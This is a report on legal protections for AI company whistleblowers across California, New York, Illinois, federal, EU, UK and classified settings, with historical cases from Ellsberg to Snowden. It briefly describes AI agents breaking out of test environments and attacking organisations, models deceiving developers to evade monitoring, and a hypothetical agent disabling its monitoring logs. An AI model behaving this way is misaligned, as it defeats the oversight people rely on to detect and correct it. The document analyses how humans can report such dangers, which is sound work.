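SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some dangers that arise from legal conduct. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in late January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI had passed both. Companies often keep such figures secret, so an employee may need confidential information to find out whether the law applies to her employer.

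The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Theft of model weights also counts if it causes injury or loss of property, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, or the staff of outside evaluators.

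A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

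- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake. But the threshold is high and hard to calculate. A risk of 40 deaths does not qualify, nor does a risk of several hundred deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help is also excluded, however large it is.

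The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about the security of model testing had a realistic concern, since the company's agents later broke out and attacked other organisations. But to rely on this part of SB 53, they would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which is a demanding standard for an employee raising concerns about test environments.

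The other kind of problem is a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 lets any employee report such violations, even one who doesn't work on safety. If the framework requires a test before release and managers skip it, the company is now breaking the law, where previously it would only have broken a promise. A company can still write a vague framework, or weaken a strict one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, which leaves its staff with less to report.

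#### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and the term might not include members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to the press, the public or an outside evaluator, even when the danger is imminent. An employee who sends test results to METR, an outside evaluator, therefore depends on her employer's permission, as OpenAI's technical contact did.

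#### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these problems anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and their response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. These duties go further than OpenAI's policy on safety concerns, under which the company promises only to tell the employee when a review ends.

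The channel has two weaknesses. An employee needs only good faith to use it but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so she could use it properly and still have no claim if the company punished her. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company from working out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

#### Remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. A judge can also temporarily block a dismissal, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to.

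California can fine a company up to $10,000 for a violation of the state's whistleblower protections and up to $1 million for failing to follow the company's own safety framework. These fines are small for a business with half a billion dollars in revenue, so the main deterrent is the threat of a lawsuit.

Companies must also tell covered employees about these rights, with a permanent notice at work or in writing every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but welcomes this duty. The duty should help, because many AI company insiders have said they do not understand their employer's reporting system.

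The effect of a report is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. The attorney general can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027 he must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports his office has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of whether AI staff use the law.

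### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes an early version that would have forbidden retaliation against staff who reported serious risks. The final version omits these protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

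AI staff in New York have better protection than most of their colleagues in California, because a broader version of the state's general whistleblower law took effect in January 2022. The old law required an actual violation that also endangered the public, according to Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded*. Employees are now protected if they reasonably believe there is either a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Central New York Business Journal reported that the law now also covers independent contractors. Unlike California's AI rules, it has no threshold of 50 casualties and is not limited to safety staff. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first.

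The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes the act's confidential reporting channels and its duty to inform every employee of her rights. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the rules on safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that covers substantial and specific dangers to the public, so AI staff there don't have to rely on the act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

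The audits give outsiders another way to get information. From 2028, large developers must give an independent auditor all the material reasonably necessary to check their compliance, whereas METR has had such access to companies' records only by invitation. An employee who chose to send the auditor a document herself still could not count on protection.

### The federal bill

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the United States who report certain AI-related concerns. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The bill would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial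 and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a person in the company with power to act. A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove its wording about failure to respond appropriately. As drafted, the bill would require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. They are probably right, because the law for federal employees has used "substantial and specific danger" for decades without the extra condition.

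They also want to protect the staff of outside evaluators, whom the bill leaves out because they are not themselves employees or contractors of the AI company. An earlier law shows how much such definitions matter. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected staff who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law.

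Retaliation complaints can also take years to investigate. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, waited nearly four years for the Labor Department to finish investigating his. Wilson and colleagues want AI staff to be able to go to court if the department has not decided their complaint within 180 days.

In August 2026 the bill was still a proposal. Two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, had offered nearly identical terms in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, and the American Subcontractors Association expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The protections could therefore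 become law quickly or be dropped during negotiations over military spending.

### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learned of a breach through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. Since November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has run an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets the sender answer follow-up questions.

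The Directive, like section 1102.5, is about breaches of the law, but a reckless release that would be legal in most of the United States may be an infringement in Europe. This is because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk of losing control of a model. The Directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them.

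The EU Directive also protects some people who go to the press. An employee can disclose a breach publicly if she has reported it to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authority would probably not deal with the breach. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the Directive operates through the employment laws of EU countries, so it probably would not stop a California employer from dismissing her.

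Britain's Employment Rights Act, which also overrides some NDAs, covers disclosures about likely dangers to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A worker can tell her employer, her lawyer or an official body that the government has listed for that subject. Britain has no general AI regulator, so she might have to fit her concern to the remit of the Information Commissioner or the Health and Safety Executive. She can also report concerns about the listed subjects to a Member of Parliament.

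An employee may go to a newspaper only if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and is acting reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she must also have told her employer or the listed body first, or have reason to fear retaliation. The law relaxes these last conditions for exceptionally serious failures. Compensation for an unfairly dismissed whistleblower has no upper limit.

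| Law | Who can use it | Covers dangers that are legal? | Protects going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only catastrophic risks | No |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes | No |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Yes | No |
| Proposed federal bill, S.1792 | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
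| EU, AI Act and Directive | Most people with a work connection | Mostly no, but more dangers are illegal | After official inaction, or in an emergency |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers | Yes | Under strict conditions |

### The trade-secret objection

Companies worry that a law this broad would let their staff give away valuable secrets, and the Institute for Law & AI takes the objection seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

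Both dangers arise when the information reaches competitors or the public, and they are much smaller when an employee reports confidentially to a government office. SB 53 covers only disclosures made inside the company or to government authorities. The federal bill, S.1792, adds only members of Congress. Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of serious risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even when the method behind it is, and that they know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. A government office can still leak information or suffer a break-in, so it should not collect model weights it does not need. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law for similar reasons.

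The immunity in federal trade-secret law covers only reports of suspected violations of law. SB 53 may therefore protect an employee from retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but she may still be unsure whether the company could sue her over a trade secret in the report.

The institute sets out three choices for legislators:

1. Should the law create a particular office or hotline for reports? The institute thinks it should, because staff would know where to go and the office could learn to handle sensitive material securely.
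2. Who can report, and about what? It would protect anyone who believes in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger, including contractors and the staff of outside auditors.
3. Can a contract remove the protection? The institute would make any such term unenforceable.

The institute was commenting on an early draft of SB 53. Legislators later improved the bill by lowering the threshold from more than 100 casualties to more than 50 and explicitly banning contracts that prevent protected reports. But they also removed contractors and unpaid advisers, whose inclusion the institute had called close to ideal. That loss outweighs the improvements, because people whom AI companies don't employ do some of the most searching tests of models.

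### When the work is classified

For classified work, the recipient of a report must have a clearance and a need to know, as well as legal authority to receive it. California's attorney general will usually have neither a clearance nor a need to know. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of defence contractors and subcontractors who report gross mismanagement or waste on a Pentagon contract, an abuse of authority, a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic, so an engineer on a Pentagon contract who reports one has broader protection than most of her colleagues who work on commercial products. Gitau and colleagues cite a parallel law for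 employees of contractors to other federal agencies.

An employee of a company with a Pentagon contract can report misconduct to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, or someone at her company responsible for investigating misconduct. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. She can sue if the department denies relief or has not acted within 210 days.

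Sometimes a government customer presses a contractor to punish an employee. The Senate passed a bill on 21 May 2026 to protect staff from reprisals ordered by a federal official (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill then needed the House's approval.

Section 4701 creates no new right to disclose classified information, so an employee may tell a member of Congress that she has a concern but cannot email the classified details. It also excludes work for the intelligence agencies, including those that belong to the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency.

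#### Who decides whether Congress hears

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. An urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress; or a reprisal for reporting. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count.

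The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's directions for contacting them securely.

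The inspector general judges the complaint, and the head of the agency it concerns controls when it reaches Congress. Under the Act, courts cannot review either official's actions. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint that the inspector general had judged credible and urgent.

Despite its title, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. Later laws did, and Congress extended them to intelligence contractors' staff in 2018. These laws protect people who report classified information to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not people who disclose it to journalists.

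In Europe and Britain, too, whistleblower protection mostly does not extend to disclosures restricted by secrecy law. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes, and its Whistleblower Directive leaves classified information to national law. In Britain, a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act.

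### The same concern on two networks

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco discovers that an AI agent her company has already released sometimes switches off the logs that let people monitor it. She has seen this only in tests designed to provoke it. She fears that the agent could carry out a major cyberattack before anyone noticed. Her managers disagree with her. They have assessed the risk, followed the company's safety framework, made no false statements and broken no law.

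#### A commercial deployment in California

She works for a large frontier developer and is responsible for this type of risk, so she is a covered employee. She can raise the matter with her manager or report it through the anonymous channel, which entitles her to monthly updates and puts her report before the directors within a quarter. She can also take her test results directly to the attorney general, without waiting for the directors, if she has reasonable cause to believe that an attack could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An attack on hospitals might meet that threshold, but one that exposed a few companies' files probably would not.

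An employee may also send the results to a federal agency, although no agency has clear power to order the product off the market. Sending them to a member of Congress is riskier. SB 53 does not protect the employee if she sends them to METR without permission or to a newspaper. She can state her general fears publicly without revealing anything confidential, but the company may dismiss her for it.

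Small changes to the facts would alter her position. If she worked on the agent's user interface, she might not be a covered employee, and section 1102.5 would not help because nobody had broken a law. If she worked in the company's New York office, she could report the danger to a public body without estimating casualties, though she would normally have to try to tell the company first. If the agent had deceived the company in real use in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have had to report it to the state within 15 days. If it had failed to do so, any employee could have reported that violation.

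#### A classified network

Now suppose the Pentagon runs the same agent on a classified network, and she supports it there as a cleared employee of the contractor. The agent's behaviour and the details of the system are classified. SB 53 helps her little, and she cannot put her evidence into the company's ordinary anonymous channel. Her manager and most of the directors may not have clearances.

She can tell a cleared person at the company who investigates such problems, or the officials who manage the contract. They can change how the military uses the agent, which California's attorney general could not. If they dismiss her concern, she can take it to the Pentagon's inspector general over a secure system. Section 4701 would protect all these reports if she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That protection would be less certain if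 the people in danger were soldiers or foreign civilians, who may not count as "the public".

She can also tell a member of Congress that she has a safety concern about a Pentagon AI system and would like to discuss it securely, but she can share classified details only in an authorised meeting with people cleared to hear them. If the customer were the National Security Agency, she would lose the protection of section 4701 and have to use the 1998 Act. An inspector general might then treat the unreliable logs as a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, or might treat her complaint as a disagreement about how much risk to accept, which the Act excludes.

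Giving the evidence to METR could now be a crime, unless the government had cleared the evaluators for the work. She could also lose her clearance, and therefore her job, while an inspector general investigated whether her report was the reason.

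## Disclosures from defence and intelligence work

For more than fifty years, people in American and British defence and intelligence work have chosen between raising concerns through official routes, going to the press and staying silent. Their cases are much better documented than any at an AI company. The same questions apply to each case: what the person could see, what they objected to, whom they told first, what answer they got, what they disclosed, and what then happened to them and to the policy.

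### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon. He had worked on a Top Secret history of American decisions about Vietnam between 1945 and 1968, and had access to all 7,000 pages. He concluded from it that several presidents had misled the public about a war their own advisers doubted they could win. He began photocopying the history in October 1969.

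Ellsberg first took the Pentagon Papers to Congress. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the Pentagon for the papers and was not given them, but he would not release Ellsberg's copy. Senator George McGovern also declined. Ellsberg then turned to a reporter at *The New York Times*, which began publishing the papers on 13 June 1971. He kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the press because he did not want to disrupt diplomacy.

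The Nixon administration got court orders that stopped the newspapers from publishing the documents for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The decision protected the newspapers but not Ellsberg, who faced charges that could have brought 115 years in prison. No court had accepted his reasons for leaking when the judge dismissed the charges in May 1973 because of government misconduct, which included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

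The effect on the war is unclear. American troops were already leaving Vietnam, and the last combat units stayed until 1973. The government had warned that publication would endanger soldiers, but Delmas (2015) writes in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that no evidence ever supported this.

### Thomas Drake and the National Security Agency group

William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Binney had helped to develop ThinThread, a system for analysing intercepted data with built-in privacy protections, and all three men favoured it. The agency preferred Trailblazer, a much more expensive project. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency also began to collect Americans' communications data without warrants. The three men retired that October, while Thomas Drake, a senior executive who shared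 their objections, stayed.

Drake first took his concerns to high-ranking NSA officials and then to members of Congress and their staff, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). In 2002 the retired employees and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste in Trailblazer. Drake joined the complaint but asked the inspector general's office to keep his part anonymous because he still worked at the NSA.

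The inspector general investigated and finished in mid-2005. About 90 percent of the public version of the report was blacked out, so outsiders could not tell whether the complainants had been right. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, but the warrantless surveillance continued.

In about 2006 Drake began talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He denied giving her anything classified. The following year, FBI agents searched the homes of all five people while looking for the source of a different story, the *New York Times*'s account of the warrantless programme. Prosecutors charged only Drake. The indictment of April 2010 contained ten felony counts, some under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison.

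Just before trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. He got a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Aftergood (2011), in *Handling of Drake Leak Case was "Unconscionable," Court Said*, reports that the judge compared the government's conduct to British tyranny before the American Revolution. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store. After the sentencing he said the investigation had left him and four colleagues "personally and professionally shattered", as Jiang reported in *No Jail Time, Fine For Ex-NSA Official In Leaking Case*.

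The inspector general's office may have failed Drake in a worse way, by helping to prosecute him after promising him anonymity. John Crane, who handled whistleblower cases there, later alleged that his colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence, and lied to the judge. Mark Hertsgaard, who published Crane's account in a 2016 book and in The Nation, reports that the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency for whistleblower cases, found a "substantial likelihood" that the allegations were true. That finding was enough to require a new investigation, but it did not establish that the allegations were true.

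### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden had a junior job with very wide access, as a systems administrator for a contractor at the NSA's site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, using two ordinary tools that administrators also used for legitimate work. The downloads set off no alarm because his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. He later searched colleagues' personal network drives and persuaded some of them to give him their credentials. One of them lost his clearance and resigned.

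The committee said Snowden took 1.5 million documents, a figure his side disputes. He contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras in January. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong. The first article, on 5 June, revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. He named himself as the source four days later, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since.

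According to The Nation, Snowden held some documents back and let journalists decide what to print instead of publishing the files himself. By August 2016 they had published or referred to less than 0.1% of the documents the committee counted. But the committee believed that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with privacy. Editing reduces the harm from publication, but not from any copies that a foreign government may have obtained. The committee cites a Russian politician who said that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow. This is weak evidence, and Snowden denies it.

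#### Did he raise his concerns first?

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported problematic programmes to more than ten officials. The committee asked the NSA for evidence and found none. It found three contacts with people whose job included receiving complaints or legal questions:

- In 2006, as a new CIA employee, he complained to the agency's inspector general about his managers. The office answered the next day, and he soon withdrew the complaint.
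- In June 2012 he visited an NSA compliance office, upset that he had failed a course on surveillance rules. The training officer remembered no objection to the surveillance itself.
- In April 2013 he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether an executive order could override a statute. A lawyer replied that it could not.

The last question raises a real issue, because much of the NSA's foreign surveillance rests on an executive order. But Snowden did not name any programme in the email, and he had been copying files for nine months when he sent it.

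Republicans and Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to adopt its report on Edward Snowden, and the committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) called him a "disgruntled employee". The committee pointed out that he was reprimanded for an angry email to a manager shortly before he began the downloads. Snowden had said his breaking point was the March 2013 testimony in which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, misled Congress about surveillance, but the downloads started eight months earlier.

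The dates seriously weaken Snowden's story about Clapper, though someone can collect documents for months before deciding to release them. The rest of the report deserves some suspicion. Committee staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with the co-workers. The summary says Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency, but a footnote mentions an associate who claimed to have seen official records showing that he did. An article in Common Dreams (2016) called the published summary "aggressively dishonest".

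In the report, a co-worker from an earlier posting remembered Snowden saying that the government had gone too far on surveillance, which complicates the report's conclusion. Snowden told *The Guardian* that colleagues and supervisors had warned him he was "playing with fire". Such conversations leave no record, and a supervisor who brushed one off has little reason to remember it. Most likely, he grumbled to people around him and never made a formal complaint. Whether he "raised concerns" then depends on whether grumbling counts. Most employers should count it, because most objections begin that way.

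#### What he learned from Drake

Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake "there wouldn't have been an Edward Snowden". He had watched Drake, a far more senior official, take his concerns to his superiors, Congress and the inspector general, and lose nearly everything. Snowden told *The Guardian* that anyone who took a serious matter to an inspector general could expect the office to "flush it, and you with it".

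Snowden also drew a lesson about evidence. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which has represented both Snowden and Drake, told The Nation that earlier NSA whistleblowers could not prove their case because the government had classified the proof, and that officials denied everything. Ellsberg, looking back on Snowden's success, said that people who go to the press have to bring many documents. The treatment of Drake may therefore have both moved the next disclosure from an official channel to the newspapers and made it much bigger.

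This is Snowden's own account, given after the event, and it presents him favourably. A grievance against his managers could also have played a part. The committee answers that the 1998 Act on intelligence whistleblowers and a Pentagon regulation protected him. It concedes, however, that the Act did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. Drake had used the same routes and was still indicted. According to The Daily Dot, Crane had more reason than most to distrust the system, but he refused to condone Snowden's choice and thought Snowden had left a legal route untried.

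#### The 2020 ruling and the change in policy

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after the first article. Earlier that year, an appeals court in New York had ruled that the programme exceeded what Congress had authorised. On 2 September 2020 a second appeals court, in California, reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Moalin*, the case of four US residents convicted of conspiring to support a foreign terrorist organisation.

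The judges held that the collection had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They also suspected that it was unconstitutional but did not rule on that, according to DW's *US court rules NSA surveillance program was illegal* (2020). They upheld the convictions because they found that the illegal collection had not tainted the evidence at trial. Officials had cited the case as proof that the programme caught terrorists, but the court found their claims "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record", according to South China Morning Post's *NSA mass spying exposed by Snowden was illegal, US court rules*.

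The ruling vindicates Snowden on one programme. He also revealed surveillance of foreigners abroad and of foreign leaders, much of which was legal under American law and continued. A court probably would not have ruled on the phone records without his disclosures. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out another challenge to NSA surveillance because the people suing could not show that the agency had monitored them, which hardly anyone could do while the programmes were secret.

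Congress had changed the law by August 2016, but the agency still had not completed all the security improvements it had listed after the leak.

### Three more leakers and two contrasts

Katharine Gun worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Daniel Hale was a contractor at the US agency that analyses maps and satellite images.

| Person | Objection | Told first | Disclosed | What followed |
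|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katharine Gun, translator | American request for help in spying on UN Security Council members before the Iraq war | A friend, who passed it towards the press | One email, 2003 | Lost her job; prosecutors dropped the case in 2004 |
| Chelsea Manning, army analyst | Conduct of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | Two newspapers, without success | About 750,000 documents, 2010 | 35-year sentence, of which she served about seven |
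| Daniel Hale, contractor | Drone strikes | A reporter | Documents on how the strikes worked, 2014 | 45 months in prison |
| Jack Teixeira, airman | None of substance | Friends in an online chat group | Intelligence on Ukraine and much else, 2022–23 | 15 years in prison |
| Unnamed CIA officer | President Trump's pressure on Ukraine | The CIA's chief lawyer, through a colleague | A written complaint to an inspector general, 2019 | Threats, but no charges; the House impeached Trump |

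Gun's disclosure was the narrowest. She hoped to stop the invasion of Iraq, which went ahead less than three weeks after *The Observer* printed the email. She soon admitted the leak. Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted to save lives and asked for the government's legal advice on the war. Prosecutors then offered no evidence.

Manning's disclosure was the broadest, and WikiLeaks eventually published a quarter of a million diplomatic cables from it with people's names left in. By her own statement in court, Manning had already sent WikiLeaks her first files when she told a superior that Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing a pamphlet about corruption. He told her to drop it. Delmas credits her with trying the chain of command because of this report. The incident may have hardened her views, but it does not explain why she started leaking.

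Teixeira seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends. He had no concern to report, so an inspector general or ethics hotline would not have helped, but tighter access controls might have stopped him. A company will miss people like him if it treats every leak as a failure of its internal channels. If it prepares only for people like him, though, it will treat employees with real concerns, like Drake, as thieves. American courts make little allowance for this difference in motive. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, so Hale could not have asked a jury to weigh what the public had learned about drone strikes.

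The 2019 complaint went through the channels that officials recommend. A CIA officer had heard from several colleagues that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The officer first raised this with the CIA's chief lawyer through a colleague, then filed a complaint on 12 August with the intelligence community's inspector general, who judged it credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. It reached the congressional committees only because the inspector general told them it existed. They received it in late September, after several weeks of pressure.

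The official route worked in that Congress learned of the matter within two months and no classified document went to a newspaper. On 11 September Trump released the military aid he had withheld from Ukraine, though by then he was also under other pressure to do so. But he publicly likened the officer's sources to spies, his supporters circulated a name they said was the officer's, and in April 2020 he dismissed the inspector general. Someone at an AI company who studied this case might conclude that the official route can succeed if the official handling the complaint is willing to lose their job.

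### What the famous cases leave out

Historians know about the famous cases because the disclosures became public. Journalists have nothing to report when an inspector general quietly resolves a complaint or an analyst keeps her doubts to herself. The famous cases therefore make official channels look worse than they are and hide how many people never spoke.

The available counts are rough. The Pentagon inspector general's hotline receives more than 10,000 contacts a year, mostly about ordinary matters such as misconduct by managers. The House committee says it routinely receives disclosures from intelligence contractors, without saying how many or what came of them. In the unfinished review of 190 reprisal complaints, by contrast, agencies had upheld one. That figure measures protection from retaliation, though, and an agency might fix a problem and still punish the person who reported it.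 Snowden himself has asked for "a public record of success stories". Such a record would be valuable, and agencies could publish much of it without naming programmes.

Prosecutions are just as unrepresentative of leaks. The 39 referrals a year under Obama add up to about 310 suspected leaks. By the usual count, his administration prosecuted about eight people for leaking, roughly one for every 40 referrals. Several referrals can concern one person, and many leaks never lead to a referral. Even known sources can escape prosecution. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, publicly admitted in 2008 that he had told *The New York Times* about the warrantless surveillance, and prosecutors never charged him.

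Anyone weighing the risk of a leak from these cases would overestimate both the chance of prison and the chance of changing history.

### Who may judge the public interest?

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political scientist Rahul Sagar offers a careful defence of leaks, although he dislikes them. He starts from the problem that a president needs secrecy to protect the country, but the public cannot tell whether he is abusing it because the evidence is secret. Congress and the courts are supposed to check him, yet both tend to defer to the executive on national security. That leaves leaks as the only dependable way for outsiders to learn of hidden wrongdoing. But a leaker is an unelected private individual making a decision about national security on everyone's behalf.

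Sagar would keep leaking illegal but set conditions under which it is still morally justified. Delmas reaches her own conditions by a different argument. She considers whether leaking classified information is wrong because it breaks a promise, betrays the country or does harm, and finds that none of these makes it wrong in every case. A promise to hide a crime has little moral weight, for example, and some leaks do no harm. She argues that leaking is wrong in a democracy because it is "political vigilantism". The leaker challenges how the state uses its power by crossing the boundaries that citizens have indirectly authorised around state secrets. This is a strong reason against leaking, but other reasons can outweigh it.

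| Question | Sagar | Delmas |
|---|---|---|
| What must the secret concern? | An abuse of public authority | Serious wrongdoing, or policies the public ought to know about and debate |
| How good must the evidence be? | Clear and convincing | No separate condition |
| Must the person try lawful routes first? | Not one of his five conditions | Usually, unless they would be useless |
| How much harm is acceptable? | No disproportionate threat to public safety, and as limited a disclosure as possible | The person must take serious precautions, such as editing and choosing recipients with care |
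| Must the person be named? | Yes, except when revealing gross wrongdoing | No separate condition |

They disagree most about lawful secrets. Suppose a leaker reveals that the United States is using a new technology to monitor the leaders of a hostile country, and the public debates the spying and decides it was right. Sagar points out in *Democratic Platitudes* that the method is useless by then, so nobody can carry out the public's decision. A leaker who exposes a lawful programme to start a debate has therefore already decided part of it. He adds that the public seldom remembers much from such debates for long. Journalists had described many of the NSA's abilities decades earlier, yet Americans were still shocked in 2013.

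Delmas would let the leaker go ahead if the programme was important enough, because citizens cannot consent to a policy they do not know about. Secrecy also settles the question in advance, usually in favour of the people keeping the secret. Sagar's objection is still strong where disclosure destroys something irreplaceable, but it is weaker where the public could have learned that a programme existed without learning how it worked.

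Sagar's own rule is hard to apply because an official has to decide whether she is looking at an abuse before any open court has ruled. The phone-records programme is an example. By 2013 a secret court had repeatedly approved it, and Sagar considered it lawful. Scheuerman (2015), in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"*, objected that Snowden's central claim was that the surveillance was illegal, and that Sagar came close to treating whatever officials call lawful as lawful. Later rulings support Scheuerman on this programme, but they do not justify the disclosures about foreign leaders. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*, Sagar continued to think that Snowden and Manning had done the country great harm, though he felt some sympathy for both.

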